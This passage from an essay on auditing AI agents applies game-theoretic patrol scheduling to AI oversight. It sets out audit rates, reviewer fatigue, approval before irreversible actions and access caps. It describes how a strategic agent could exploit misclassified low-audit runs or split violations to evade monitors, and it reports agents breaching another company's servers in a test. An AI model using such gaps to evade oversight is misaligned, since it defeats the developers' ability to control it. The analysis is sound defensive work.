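*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, the software that replaced this routine. The police began using it for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. ARMOR treats the problem as a game in which the police commit to a probability for each possible deployment, and attackers observe those probabilities before choosing a target. Experts estimate what each side would gain or lose at each target, and the software allows for several types of attacker, from amateurs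 to well-financed terrorists.

In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, two of which lead to valuable targets. The software might assign the checkpoints to both valuable roads 70% of the time and pair each valuable road with the third road 15% of the time. Each valuable road would then have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the third road 30% of the time. Officers can override a schedule, for example because of specific intelligence. But frequent overrides would move coverage away from the calculated percentages, so the software warns officers when they force a deployment it would rarely schedule.

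*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence on how well ARMOR worked. In the model, three dog teams that followed ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. This supports weighting by stakes, but it was calculated from the software's own assumptions. In laboratory games where people earned money by attacking guarded targets, ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition tested.

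The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, one of which turned up 16 handguns and several rifles. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, and the researchers did not have comparable figures from before 2007. They could not measure deterrence, because that would require knowing how many attacks would otherwise have happened. Turning the system off on some days to compare results would have been impractical and perhaps unethical. External security experts and the police judged it a success, and officers had not changed its recommended schedules.

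The experts' estimates of gains and losses were uncertain too. When the researchers quadrupled the harm from every successful attack, the schedules hardly changed, probably because the allocation of a fixed number of patrols depends mainly on how the targets compare. They cautioned that other changes to the estimates could alter the schedules greatly.

### How much auditing a catastrophe can justify

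Even a very large potential disaster doesn't justify unlimited auditing of a single run, because each further audit catches less than the one before. Suppose a violation would do $1 billion of harm, an audit costs $50, and auditors check the run before the harm occurs. The next table gives the lowest probability of a violation at which each further audit is worth its cost, ignoring deterrence.

| Audit of the same run | Extra chance of catching a violation | Worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above |
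|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80% | 1 in 16 million |
| 2nd | 16% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 3rd | 3.2% | 1 in 640,000 |
| 4th | 0.64% | 1 in 128,000 |

A developer who put the chance of a violation at one in a million and the harm at $1 billion would stop after two audits. Each fivefold increase in the assumed harm justifies only one more audit, so a developer who put the harm at $10 billion would want four. If the auditors share blind spots, later audits add even less and the developer should stop sooner.

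Labeling too many runs critical is a bigger danger to the budget. If the developer put all ten million in that tier, two audits each would cost $1 billion. A run should therefore count as critical only if it has a specific route to serious harm, such as particular credentials or payment systems the agent could reach. The possibility that a sufficiently clever agent might find a way applies to every run, so it can't help sort them. This rule will miss some dangers that nobody has thought of, which is another reason to keep random audits everywhere.

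### Reviewers' time

At forty audits a day each, almost nineteen people would need a year to complete the 186,000 audits in the example, and nearly all of those audits would find nothing. Long stretches without findings make people less likely to spot a real violation. If auditors in the sensitive tier caught 60% of the violations in the runs they audited, down from 80%, the overall chance of catching a violation there would drop from 50% to 37.5%. To get back to 50%, the developer would have to audit 83% of the tier's runs, which would tire the auditors further.

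The developer can break this cycle by giving the routine audits to a stronger AI system. The required chance of catching a violation in routine runs is only about 1%, so an auditor that missed half the violations it reviewed would be good enough if the developer raised the audit rate from 1.2% to 2%. People would still do about 64,000 audits, or roughly 27,500 if alarms replaced some of the random audits in the sensitive tier as described above. That is less than a year's work for three people. Critical runs should have their own queue so that reviewers don't come to them after a day of false alarms. The developer should also measure *d* regularly with planted tests instead of assuming that it stays at 80%.

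### Runs with hidden stakes

Sorting runs in advance assumes that the developer knows what an agent could do in them. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff thought they were running a contained hacking test, but the agents reached another company's servers. Developers should therefore sort runs by the access an agent has or could plausibly gain, not by its task description. If an agent obtains new credentials or reaches an unexpected network, developers should move its run to a higher tier at once.

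Some runs will still end up in the wrong tier, and a strategic agent would find those especially attractive. Suppose that 100 of the 9.9 million routine runs gave the agent the same opportunities as a critical run. The agent would face only a 1% chance of detection in each. But the random audits would have a 71% chance of including at least one of the 100, and could reveal the sorting error even if the agent had behaved well. To find such errors, auditors have to record what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

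Developers may want a language model to sort the runs, since people can't read ten million task descriptions. Rabanser and colleagues used language models to judge the severity of agents' violations, and they list the reliability of those judgements as a limitation of their study. A model that sorts runs will need random checks too, especially of the runs it rates as harmless.

### Harm that cannot be undone

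An audit after the run prevents little harm if the money has gone or the data has leaked. It can still deter an agent, but only one that has something to lose and believes the audit will happen. For irreversible harm, the check has to come before the action. In the critical tier of the example, that means holding the action until two auditors have approved it. If an agent attempted one violation that would cause $1 billion of harm, the expected loss would be $40 million if the two approvals were independent, compared with the full $1 billion if the auditors read the run a day later.

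Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. They suggest that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, and that a coding agent might face stricter requirements for destructive operations. Waiting for a person's approval slows the work, which would be intolerable for ten million runs but is probably acceptable for 1,000.

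Limiting what the agent can do is often better still, since it reduces the harm even if the agent has nothing to lose. A cap that reduced the gain from a critical violation a hundredfold would lower the ratio of gain to loss from 19 to 0.19. Auditing about 20% of runs once would then be enough to deter a violation, though the developer would have to watch for agents that split a large violation into many small ones. If a developer can neither limit the harm from an action nor check the action in time, raising the audit rate will not make the run safe, and the developer should not give the agent the access it needs to take that action.
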